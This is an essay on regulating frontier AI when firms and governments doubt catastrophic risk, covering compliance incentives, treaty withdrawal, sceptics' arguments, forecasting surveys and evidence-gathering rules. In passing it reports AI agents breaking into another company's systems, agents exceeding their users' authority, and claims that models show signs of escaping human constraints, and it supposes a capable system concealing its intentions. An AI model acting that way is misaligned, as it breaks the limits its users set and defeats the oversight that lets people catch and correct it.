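# Regulating AI When Developers and States Doubt the Risk

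## Why disbelief in a hazard makes a rule hard to sustain

A precautionary rule restricts an activity before anyone has shown that the harm it guards against occurs. States have agreed on such rules for marine pollution, industrial chemicals and genetically modified organisms, and in the past few years legislators have proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the AI proposals would regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over a system. Many of the developers and governments concerned think these catastrophes are unlikely or imaginary. A legislative analysis of California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, said it dealt with dangers from models "not yet known to exist". The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade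 group, answered that such scenarios had "no basis in reality". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes both.

A party that expects a harm has a reason to obey a rule that makes the harm less likely, while a party that does not expect it sees only the burden of complying. The second party may still obey because it fears a fine or respects the law, but its compliance then depends entirely on those other reasons.

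### Obeying, accepting and evading

Compliance means doing what a rule requires, for whatever reason. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, adopts a similar definition from the political scientist Oran Young, under which a party complies when its behaviour conforms to what the rule prescribes. This definition does not depend on what the party believes or what the rule achieves. Simmons points out that a badly designed pollution agreement could achieve high compliance and have little effect on pollution.

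Buy-in is stronger, because the party accepts the rule as justified, or at least as binding. People who think a rule is mistaken may still accept it as binding if they believe its maker has the right to their obedience. This belief is called legitimacy. A driver who considers a speed limit absurd but keeps to it on an empty road with no camera is treating the limit as legitimate.

A firm evades a rule when it escapes the rule's purpose, whether by breaking the rule in secret, relabeling the activity so that the rule no longer covers it, or moving the activity somewhere else. Only the secret breach is illegal. For example, if a law covers AI training runs above a certain size, a developer that splits one large run into two smaller ones may well have complied with the law as written.

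Developers also doubt different things. One thinks the hazard does not exist, another thinks it is real but decades away, and a third may think it is real and near but doubt that the rule would reduce it, perhaps because rivals abroad will carry on regardless. Druzin and colleagues sort hazards by the state of the science into those on which scientists agree, those accepted as possible but of unclear likelihood, and those whose existence experts dispute. They put human extinction from AI in the third group. This sorting works fairly well for doubt about whether a hazard exists, but it omits doubt about whether a rule would reduce the hazard, which even complete scientific consensus on the danger would not remove.

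The argument so far assumes that doubters mean what they say, but doubt can also be strategic. A sincere doubter judges the hazard to be absent, tiny or far off. A strategic doubter voices doubt to delay a rule while privately believing the hazard is real, or after taking care not to find out. Sunstein (2003) observes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that people sometimes want certainty before they will accept any cost, and that well-organised private groups like to exploit this. Alarm can be strategic too, and Sunstein gives the example of farmers who invoke precaution to keep out foreign competitors. The distinction matters because new evidence can persuade a sincere doubter but has much less effect on a strategic one, who may have had the evidence all along.

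### A condition for compliance

A simple inequality shows where belief enters a firm's decision. The firm complies if

C < qF + R + L + pH

where all the amounts refer to the same period and:

- C is the cost of complying;
- q is the chance that the regulator detects a breach, and F the penalty;
- R is the market or reputational gain from complying;
- L is the weight the firm gives to the rule's legitimacy, expressed in money;
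- p is the firm's own estimate of the probability of the harm, and H the share of the harm that the firm itself would bear.

The qF part follows the economist Gary Becker, who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. In Becker's model, the number of offences depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all variable that includes the person's willingness to break the law. L belongs in that catch-all variable. Multiplying q by F is a simplification because it implies that doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine. Becker shows that this holds only for risk-neutral offenders. Those who like risk respond more to the probability, and those who dislike it respond more to the punishment.

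The figures in this example are invented. Compliance costs the firm 40 million, the chance of detection is 0.2, the penalty is 100 million, and the reputational gain is 10 million. The weight on legitimacy is zero, and the firm's share of the losses from a catastrophe is 5 billion. A believer puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%, and a sceptic puts it at 0.01%. The table gives amounts in millions.

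| Firm | C | qF | R | L | pH | Total reasons | Complies? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believer (p = 1%) | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 80 | Yes |
| Sceptic (p = 0.01%) | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 30.5 | No |
| Sceptic, q raised to 0.3 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 40.5 | Yes |
| Sceptic, C cut to 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 30.5 | Yes |
| Sceptic, L raised to 10 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 40.5 | Yes |

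The two firms face the same law, inspectors and customers, and differ only in p, their estimate of the danger. A firm switches to complying at p = 0.2%, which is far below the believer's estimate and twenty times the sceptic's. Each of the changes in the last three rows makes the sceptic comply without altering its estimate, but by a margin of only half a million, compared with the believer's 40 million. A slightly smaller inspection budget or slightly higher compliance costs would reverse the sceptic's decision in each case.

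The other kinds of doubt also lower pH. Suppose the believer expects the catastrophe in thirty-five years and discounts future losses at 5% a year. The 50 million in the pH column shrinks to about 9 million, the total falls to 39 million, and the believer stops complying. Or suppose it expects the catastrophe soon but thinks that obeying the rule would remove only a tenth of the risk. Strictly, p in the condition should be the reduction in probability that compliance brings, so pH falls to 5 million, the total falls to 35 million, and the firm refuses to comply even though it takes the hazard entirely seriously.

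Waiting does not settle the argument quickly either. If the probabilities above are yearly, the believer gives a year without a catastrophe a 99% chance and the sceptic gives it 99.99%, so such a year is hardly evidence for either view. For ten such years in a row, the chances are roughly 90% and 99.9%. And if the rule works, the believer expects years without a catastrophe too. Meanwhile, the sceptic has paid 40 million each year without seeing a benefit.

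H includes only the harm a firm can pay for, because nobody can collect more from a firm than it has. In the example, if 5 billion is everything the firm owns and the catastrophe would do 500 billion of damage, the firm counts only a hundredth of the damage. Lawyers and economists call such a firm judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the idea to frontier AI, says that an injurer with less at stake than the law assumes has too little incentive to take care. Voluntary insurance does not necessarily fix this. The economist Steven Shavell, in *The judgment proof problem* (1986), considers an injurer who buys $100,000 of liability cover when $70,000 of that liability would never have fallen on him anyway. Seven-tenths of the premium then covers losses he would not have borne, so he may rationally buy less cover or none. *When Does Regulation by Insurance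 Work?* also describes an effect in the other direction, which it credits to an economist named Beard. Some of the money a nearly insolvent firm spends on safety would otherwise have been lost in a judgment, so safety costs the firm less. Still, a large enough catastrophe weakens pH as an incentive even for a firm that believes in the risk, and disbelief weakens it further.

Evidence from ordinary regulation suggests that R and L matter. Firms comply more often than the expected penalty alone would predict, a pattern that economists call the Harrington paradox. *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001), a study of Danish farmers under agricultural pollution rules, found normative and social motives as influential as calculated ones. Farmers' awareness of the rules also mattered a great deal, and coercion by inspectors could backfire, so raising q in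 a heavy-handed way may lower L. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), a study of trucking firms, summarises earlier research as showing that firms respond not only to the threat of punishment but also to the risk of a hostile public reaction and to their managers' commitment to obeying the law. But pollution from farms and trucks can be measured, and these studies don't show how large L stays when a firm thinks the hazard is imaginary.

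### Why states are harder to bind than firms

A legislature can bind a firm without its agreement. The firm can lobby, sue, move or give up the market, but the law applies to it as long as it operates in the jurisdiction. But under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets out how treaties work, a treaty binds only its parties, who must perform it in good faith, and creates no obligations for any other state without that state's consent. A government that thinks a hazard is imaginary can therefore decline to sign.

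A state that doubts the risk can also sign a treaty and later withdraw lawfully instead of breaching it. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal on whatever terms a treaty lays down. If the treaty has no such terms, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), found that clauses permitting withdrawal are pervasive. In a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005), Helfer adds that leaving needs no other state's approval and often takes no more than notice.

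So for a state the qF term is small. Simmons notes that nobody is likely to enforce international agreements centrally, and that theorists who explain compliance by self-interest rely mainly on reputation, which falls under R. A state that breaks its word for a quick gain expects to lose later, when others trust it less. Averell Schmidt argues in the *American Journal of Political Science* that withdrawing from a treaty damages a state's relations with the other members in particular, who go on to ratify fewer agreements with it, while reactions elsewhere vary. If that is right, a sceptical state loses least by leaving a treaty whose members it had little wish to deal with.

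States do keep most of the treaties they sign, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that this does not show that enforcement hardly matters, as one school of scholars concludes. They imagine a school board member who hears no more wrong notes at concerts after a 75% cut in rehearsals and decides that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras have merely switched to easier pieces. States can likewise keep their treaties by choosing ones that require little change. The important measure is therefore a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a worked model of two countries cutting tariffs, a 5% cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

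A treaty on a disputed hazard requires a much larger change from a state that does not believe in the danger than from one that does, because the believing state would have restricted the activity to some extent anyway, while the other would have done nothing. The same treaty so needs much more enforcement for the state that does not believe. Disbelief will therefore lead less often to broken treaties than to treaties that require little or that the doubters never join.

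### The precautionary principle

A general rule of international law requiring every state to take precautions would be one way around the need for consent. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law and, together with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction. The law looks less settled. They acknowledge that the principle's exact meaning remains unclear, including whether it requires action or merely justifies it. They also cite a World Trade Organization panel that noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. Later rulings on the sea and the climate have gone further, but they concern environmental law.

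The precautionary principle has such different versions that people who endorse it can still disagree about what it requires. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is strong. It is not limited to serious or irreversible damage, and under it the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". A conference on European seas went further still, holding that if the worst case is bad enough, even a little doubt about an activity's safety is sufficient reason to stop it.

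For someone who doubts the hazard, the argument depends mostly on which version of the precautionary principle is used. Sunstein calls the weak version a truism. He thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, and that a low probability is no decisive objection to a rule. But he says the strong version "leads in no direction at all". A ban also carries risks, because it forgoes benefits, pushes people towards substitutes that may be worse, and uses up money that could have protected them from something else. Since acting and not acting both carry risk, a principle that forbids risky steps forbids both. Sunstein argues that it only seems to give guidance because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. Governments are selective too. At the time, Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about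 mad cow disease.

Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong version shifts the burden of proof without demanding the end of all risk or ignoring trade-offs. Firms would have to research the dangers of their products before any harm occurred. This answers the objection that the principle leads to paralysis, but it does little to satisfy a sincere sceptic, who must pay to disprove something he regards as fiction. As Sunstein notes, the weight of the burden depends on what counts as proof, and the parties disagree about that when experts dispute the hazard.

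For the weak version, Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, with research when the evidence is weak, public disclosure when it is stronger, and controls when it is stronger still. This leaves open what to do when parties read the same evidence differently, on which there are four main views. The first is to impose no restriction until the hazard is evident. The second is to gather evidence by requiring parties to test, report or disclose, perhaps with a restriction agreed in advance that applies only if a specified finding occurs. The third is to leave the doubter's p unchanged and change the incentives, through cheaper compliance, surer detection, larger penalties, or customers who prefer the safer product. The fourth relies on L, and holds that people will obey rules they think mistaken if the authority hears them out, treats them neutrally and with respect, and gives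 its reasons.

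## Who doubts catastrophic AI risk, and their case for waiting

The heads of several frontier developers say they believe in catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) counts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who now back such calls. The best-known doubters work elsewhere. One advises the White House, one runs the chipmaker Nvidia, one has founded a laboratory to build a different kind of AI, and two are academics. All five oppose broad restrictions on AI today, though their doubts about the risk differ.

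### What each of them doubts

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, comes closest to denying the hazard exists. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as putting a "0% chance" on the world ending in 2030 and calling the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Huang does accept that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can do damage. He calls safety "paramount", and in late September Nvidia released a product meant to stop agents from exceeding the authority their users gave them. He wants governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm", and according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026), he prefers existing laws to new ones for AI.

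Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now runs AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He considers the year's incidents, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, "totally preventable" and blames them on badly built "sandboxes", the sealed environments where developers test agents. In Seoul in October, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that current systems are not clever enough to control people, and that AI improves gradually, so no overwhelming system will appear suddenly. Both reasons concern what AI can do now and how fast it changes, so they do not rule out a later hazard. LeCun also said that developing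 AI is safer than building a jet if proper safety standards are in place, a condition few advocates of regulation would object to.

David Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. He thinks the danger is exaggerated, and says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the alarm "is becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a waiver of antitrust law or for an approval process that would supersede product liability. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would end up controlling the rules for their own benefit.

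Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades, because firms must build products, reorganise work and meet safety requirements before a new capability has much effect. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention. They accept that criminals and terrorists will misuse it, and their main doubt there is whether restricting developers would help.

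Narayanan, the academic most associated with scepticism, would now consider restricting one kind of AI research. In July 2026 he said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). In September he wrote that neither an intelligence explosion nor superintelligence was close, but that a fully closed loop, with no human involvement, could break the balance that keeps people in control. He considered such a loop a better target for regulation than computing power or predicted harm.

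The doubters also disagree about why other people are worried. Huang says that people who predict the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". LeCun thinks Amodei is "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei is sincere, and calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Regulators should distrust the companies' evidence if they accept Huang's account, but only the companies' judgement if they accept LeCun's.

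### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Surveys show that serious concern is common among AI researchers and that their estimates are unstable. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. Asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, one group gave a median answer of 5%. Another group was asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. An outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so the wording or the sampling must explain the gap, which is as large as the first median.

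In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of forecasting geopolitical and economic questions. Participants debated in teams and had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another. At the end, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times that of the superforecasters.

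The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project it ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. An adversarial collaboration is a joint project between opponents, who agree on what evidence would count before they look at it. The concerned participants were domain experts and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Both groups read and discussed each other's arguments, then searched for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100.

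| Study | Respondents | Outcome | Median estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 survey | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances | 5% |
| 2023 survey | AI researchers | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
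| 2023 collaboration | Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| 2023 collaboration | Sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

Neither side of the collaboration moved much towards the other. They expected one of the best cruxes they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by roughly one point. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), a later journal version of the study, mentions the limits of the method in its subtitle.

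The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about the longer run and about how the world tends to work. The sceptics gave more weight to the observation that large changes usually come slowly and meet resistance, while the concerned group gave more weight to arguments about what a system more capable than people would do. Their forecasts for the next few years were fairly similar and did not explain much of the disagreement. Misunderstanding did not explain much of it either, since the participants had engaged with each other's arguments at length.

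The two sides came much closer on a longer horizon. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the study's most thought-provoking conclusions. The outcome is broader than extinction, so the figures cannot be compared directly with those for 2100. Still, they suggest that many sceptics think the hazard is far off rather than imaginary.

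Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that each of the main claims about imminent superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go, so a person can accept the direction and reject the speed. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, for instance, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement.

These estimates predate the AI agents and the incidents of 2026, and 22 people are too few to generalise from. The sceptics in the collaboration were also not the people a rule would bind. But they had no products to protect, and after weeks spent on the arguments they still put the risk more than a hundred times lower than the experts did. People can evidently consider the case for the risk carefully and still sincerely doubt it.

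### What Washington and Beijing say they believe

In September 2026, President Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", Hong reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the July break-in the responsibility of OpenAI's management. Bessent thereby treats the break-in as one company's failure, which ordinary law can deal with, rather than as an early sign of a general hazard.

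The Trump administration has discussed limits on AI even though it does not believe AI will cause human extinction. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, though he gave no details. China, in its account, said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

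Official Chinese warnings about AI have meanwhile become stronger. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Party uses the journal to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay is better evidence of official views than a remark by one academic, but it doesn't commit the government to anything. Beijing could also have a strategic reason to voice alarm, because China's best models are some months behind the American ones and it would gain if the United States slowed down. Washington has a similar incentive to voice doubt, since it would give up some of its lead by slowing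 down.

### The case for waiting

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is a personal judgement. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate from the cards in the deck, but AI catastrophe has no useful class of similar past events and no precise model. The estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and puts the chance of AI causing societal collapse at 10% to 20%, concedes that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Some people also treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would rule out all future lives, and a regulator who multiplies that loss by a guessed probability can justify nearly any restriction.

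In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification when it anticipates harm that nobody has demonstrated, when it falls on toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, and when it bypasses normal lawmaking. They want advocates of such restrictions to say where they would stop, including whether they would ban open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, require approval for each new model, or stop researchers from moving abroad. If advocates cannot answer, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the advocates' demands to grow as AI improves. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the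 restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

The argument about probabilities also applies to the sceptics' numbers. Huang told an interviewer that a 10% estimate is "not grounded on science", but he has no more data behind his 0%. He also says that the doomsayers' "track record is horrible", but as the earlier example showed, years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against their view. Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful and decline to give probabilities. A legislature can't avoid judging the risk, because if it leaves an activity alone, it is in effect judging that the expected harm is smaller than the burden of a rule.

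Their challenge to name a limit is harder to dismiss. A sceptic asked to accept a small restriction today has good reason to ask what the same argument will be used to justify next year. An advocate who fixes the limit in advance gives that sceptic something to agree to.

#### Entrenching the incumbents

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on the old observation that large firms can absorb regulatory costs that small rivals cannot. A $40 million compliance bill could bankrupt a start-up but would be trivial for Anthropic, which was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November share offering, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing could reduce safety, because if it leaves only a few models in use, a flaw in one of them exposes every product built on it, much as computer worms once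 spread through the many copies of Microsoft Windows.

Critics on the left share the suspicion. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are spending investors' money quickly. They regard the proposal that the leading companies coordinate their pace as a step toward a cartel, and ask why legislators don't use existing laws. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its builders can protect everyone from it. Salvaggio describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from the evaluator METR on how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors, so outsiders cannot check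 it.

But these critics draw different conclusions from their suspicion. Sacks infers that Congress should not create an approval regime. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but wants someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. On the right, too, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, finds a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his own company. If people on all sides distrust the companies, a rule the companies drafted starts with little legitimacy, even among people who want regulation.

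Companies can profit from a rule that also prevents a disaster, so the charge of regulatory capture has no bearing on whether the hazard is real. Legislators can still examine how a proposal's costs would fall on firms of different sizes, which doesn't require judging anyone's motives. Exempting small developers removes much of the problem, at least until training becomes cheap enough for them to build something dangerous.

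Sacks's alternative is for the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, which he tells them is the easiest way not to build it. But nothing would stop a company from breaking the agreement or never joining it, and a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the rest.

#### Present harms and existing law

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, then bias, job losses in particular occupations, surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press matter far more than extinction. Some measures against catastrophe would make these problems worse by concentrating control of AI in a few companies and governments. Conversely, spreading powerful models widely limits any one company's power but could release a system that nobody can recall. They conclude that a compromise is unlikely to work, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025)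 has a section on why it is so hard to find a middle ground with those who expect rapid superintelligence.

They recommend resilience instead, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source. For example, governments can reduce the danger of engineered pathogens by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These steps also work against terrorists who don't use AI, so people who think AI adds nothing to the threat can still support them. In computer security, defenders have long used automated tools to find flaws on a scale no human can match, without restricting the tools.

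Sacks relies on product liability, under which a company pays for the damage its product causes. The European Union has moved the same way, and from 9 December 2026 it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove negligence. But liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because the damages could exceed what even a large company can pay. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that causation is also often hard to prove. Waiting depends on society building its defences in the meantime, and they acknowledge that resilience has had little money or attention, partly because it needs many agencies to cooperate and the American government is bad at that.

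#### Rules without shared reasons

The last argument is about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think the reaction to California's SB 1047 shows the harm in doing so. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the latter felt that the state had overstepped its authority by acting on premises they did not share. People who come to see one law as an imposition may give less weight to the next, so a rule could also lower compliance with laws on other subjects.

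Their evidence for this comes from taking part in the dispute over SB 1047, which never took effect, so it shows opposition to a bill rather than disobedience to a law. The principle also leaves people who believe the hazard is real bearing a risk that developers impose without asking, and they can reasonably object. Governments ordinarily restrict people who endanger others, even those who sincerely think the danger is small, as many drunk drivers do. But the state can prove to most people's satisfaction that drunk driving kills, and it can't do that for catastrophic AI risk. So the principle counts heavily against rules that rest only on a contested forecast, and less as evidence of the danger accumulates.

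### Telling sincere doubt from strategic doubt

Several of these doubters have something to gain. Nvidia sells more chips if development continues at full speed, and LeCun's laboratory is building an alternative to the systems he criticises. These interests don't prove bad faith, since people often come to believe sincerely what suits them. Huang's interests are mixed, because, as Hong observes, stronger defences against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips.

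The best evidence of whether a frontier developer sincerely doubts the risk would be what its staff write when they do not expect outsiders to read it. A company that publicly calls loss of control a fantasy while its engineers circulate plans for containing it is voicing strategic doubt. Internal documents have provided this kind of evidence in disputes about fossil-fuel companies. They usually emerge through lawsuits or whistleblowers, often years after the decision they would have informed. The absence of such documents is weaker evidence that the doubt is sincere, because a strategic doubter may have avoided the tests that would have produced them. An investigator should therefore also ask which tests the company's researchers proposed and which ones its managers refused.

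Safety spending is more ambiguous evidence of what a company believes. Every developer spends money to stop its products from embarrassing customers, and Huang can sell safety software while calling extinction risk nonsense without contradicting himself. Spending is more revealing when it addresses the specific hazard that the company denies.

Insurance and liability can reveal what a company believes about a risk by making it stake money on that belief. The firm in the earlier example would pay 40 million to comply. Suppose a regulator lets it skip compliance if its owners put up 5 billion of their own money, which they forfeit if the catastrophe occurs. Owners who sincerely put the probability at 0.01% expect to lose half a million and should accept. Owners who voice the same doubt but privately believe the probability is 1% expect to lose 50 million and should prefer to comply. Ignoring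 the cost of tying up the money, complying becomes the better choice above 0.8%. A company that calls the hazard imaginary but lobbies to escape liability for it therefore invites suspicion, though it may only fear that juries will blame it for harms it didn't cause.

This test fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money, and it is weak whenever the owners would be ruined anyway. A firm's refusal to buy insurance is also uninformative if the firm could not pay the damages it would owe. The test works best for large accidents after which the courts still function.

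Similar evidence bears on whether the alarmed companies mean what they say. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could cause serious harm. Their distress is unlikely to be part of a lobbying campaign, but it does not reveal their executives' motives. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, "given everything happening with safety". That decision looks costly, though Wimbish and Dayen might reply that the company's finances made it a bad time to sell shares.

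### Whether waiting is neutral

Waiting has an obvious attraction if evidence will arrive before the harm does. A simple condition shows how much depends on that. Suppose a government could restrict an activity now or wait for a warning that convinces everyone. Restricting now is worthwhile if

r × s × D > K

where r is the probability that the hazard is real, s is the chance that a real hazard strikes before any convincing warning, D is the damage that the early rule would have prevented, and K is the cost of having the rule in the meantime. The condition assumes that a rule adopted after a warning would come in time.

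With invented figures, let D be $10 trillion, K $20 billion and s 10%. A worried official who sets r at 20% expects the early rule to save $200 billion, which is more than K, and restricts. A sceptic who sets r at 0.1% expects it to save $1 billion and waits. If warnings are very reliable, so that s is only 0.5%, the worried official expects to save $10 billion, which is less than K, and should also wait, despite still thinking the hazard 200 times more likely than the sceptic does.

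Much of the case for waiting depends on trouble showing itself while it is small. LeCun's claim that AI improves gradually and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that its effects spread over decades both imply that it will. If they are right, waiting is sensible even for people who fear the worst. But if a capable system could conceal its intentions, or if progress suddenly accelerated, there might be no unmistakable sign before the catastrophe.

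Warnings also have to convince people who doubt the risk. The incidents of 2026 alarmed many people in the industry, but LeCun blamed them on leaky sandboxes and Bessent on bad management. Participants in the adversarial collaboration expected the answer to even one of their best questions about the years to 2030 to close only a twentieth of the gap between them. A government that waits for agreement may therefore wait through several events that half its advisers regard as warnings. This lends some support to the objection that calls for more evidence can postpone action indefinitely, even when people make them in good faith.

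Restriction can also be hard to reverse. Kapoor and Narayanan fear a permanent expansion of state power over what people may build and publish, and if a rule outlives its purpose, K must include the harm it does after the first year. Forgone medical or scientific advances are real losses too. Yet in their own example, encryption, a government withdrew a mistaken restriction within a couple of decades, though the harm was considerable, whereas extinction is permanent. This difference doesn't justify every precaution, because r × s may still be tiny, but waiting does rely on warnings arriving in time.

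Narayanan's exception for recursive self-improvement fits this reasoning. People notice trouble in AI research because they take part in it. If AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop, people might no longer understand the work well enough to notice. OpenAI, in a statement that Narayanan quotes with approval, says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. A leading sceptic and a frontier developer therefore agree that the absence of harm so far is not enough reason to go ahead with it, although they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

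## The case for rules that gather evidence before they restrict

Waiting for evidence works only if somebody produces it. Developers are usually best placed to do so, but they may lose money if the results are bad. Supporters of evidence-seeking rules therefore want governments to make developers test their systems, report what goes wrong and disclose what they know, while leaving them free to build and sell. A sceptic can accept these duties without conceding that the hazard exists, and may expect the results to show that it doesn't.

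The Trump administration has behaved roughly this way. It asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities, a concern that doesn't require believing AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government later asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that there was time to assess what the model could do. OpenAI then released the model to the public in July 2026, two months before the president called an AI takeover a hoax.

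### Demands for evidence as a means of delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the first goal of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They are responding to people such as Governor Newsom, who wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". They argue that officials who demand a lot of evidence before requiring any transparency make that evidence harder to get.

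Industries have made such demands before to delay regulation. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues black out the subjects of these remarks, print them beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which subject each is about. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of denial and later broke with the company. Green called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

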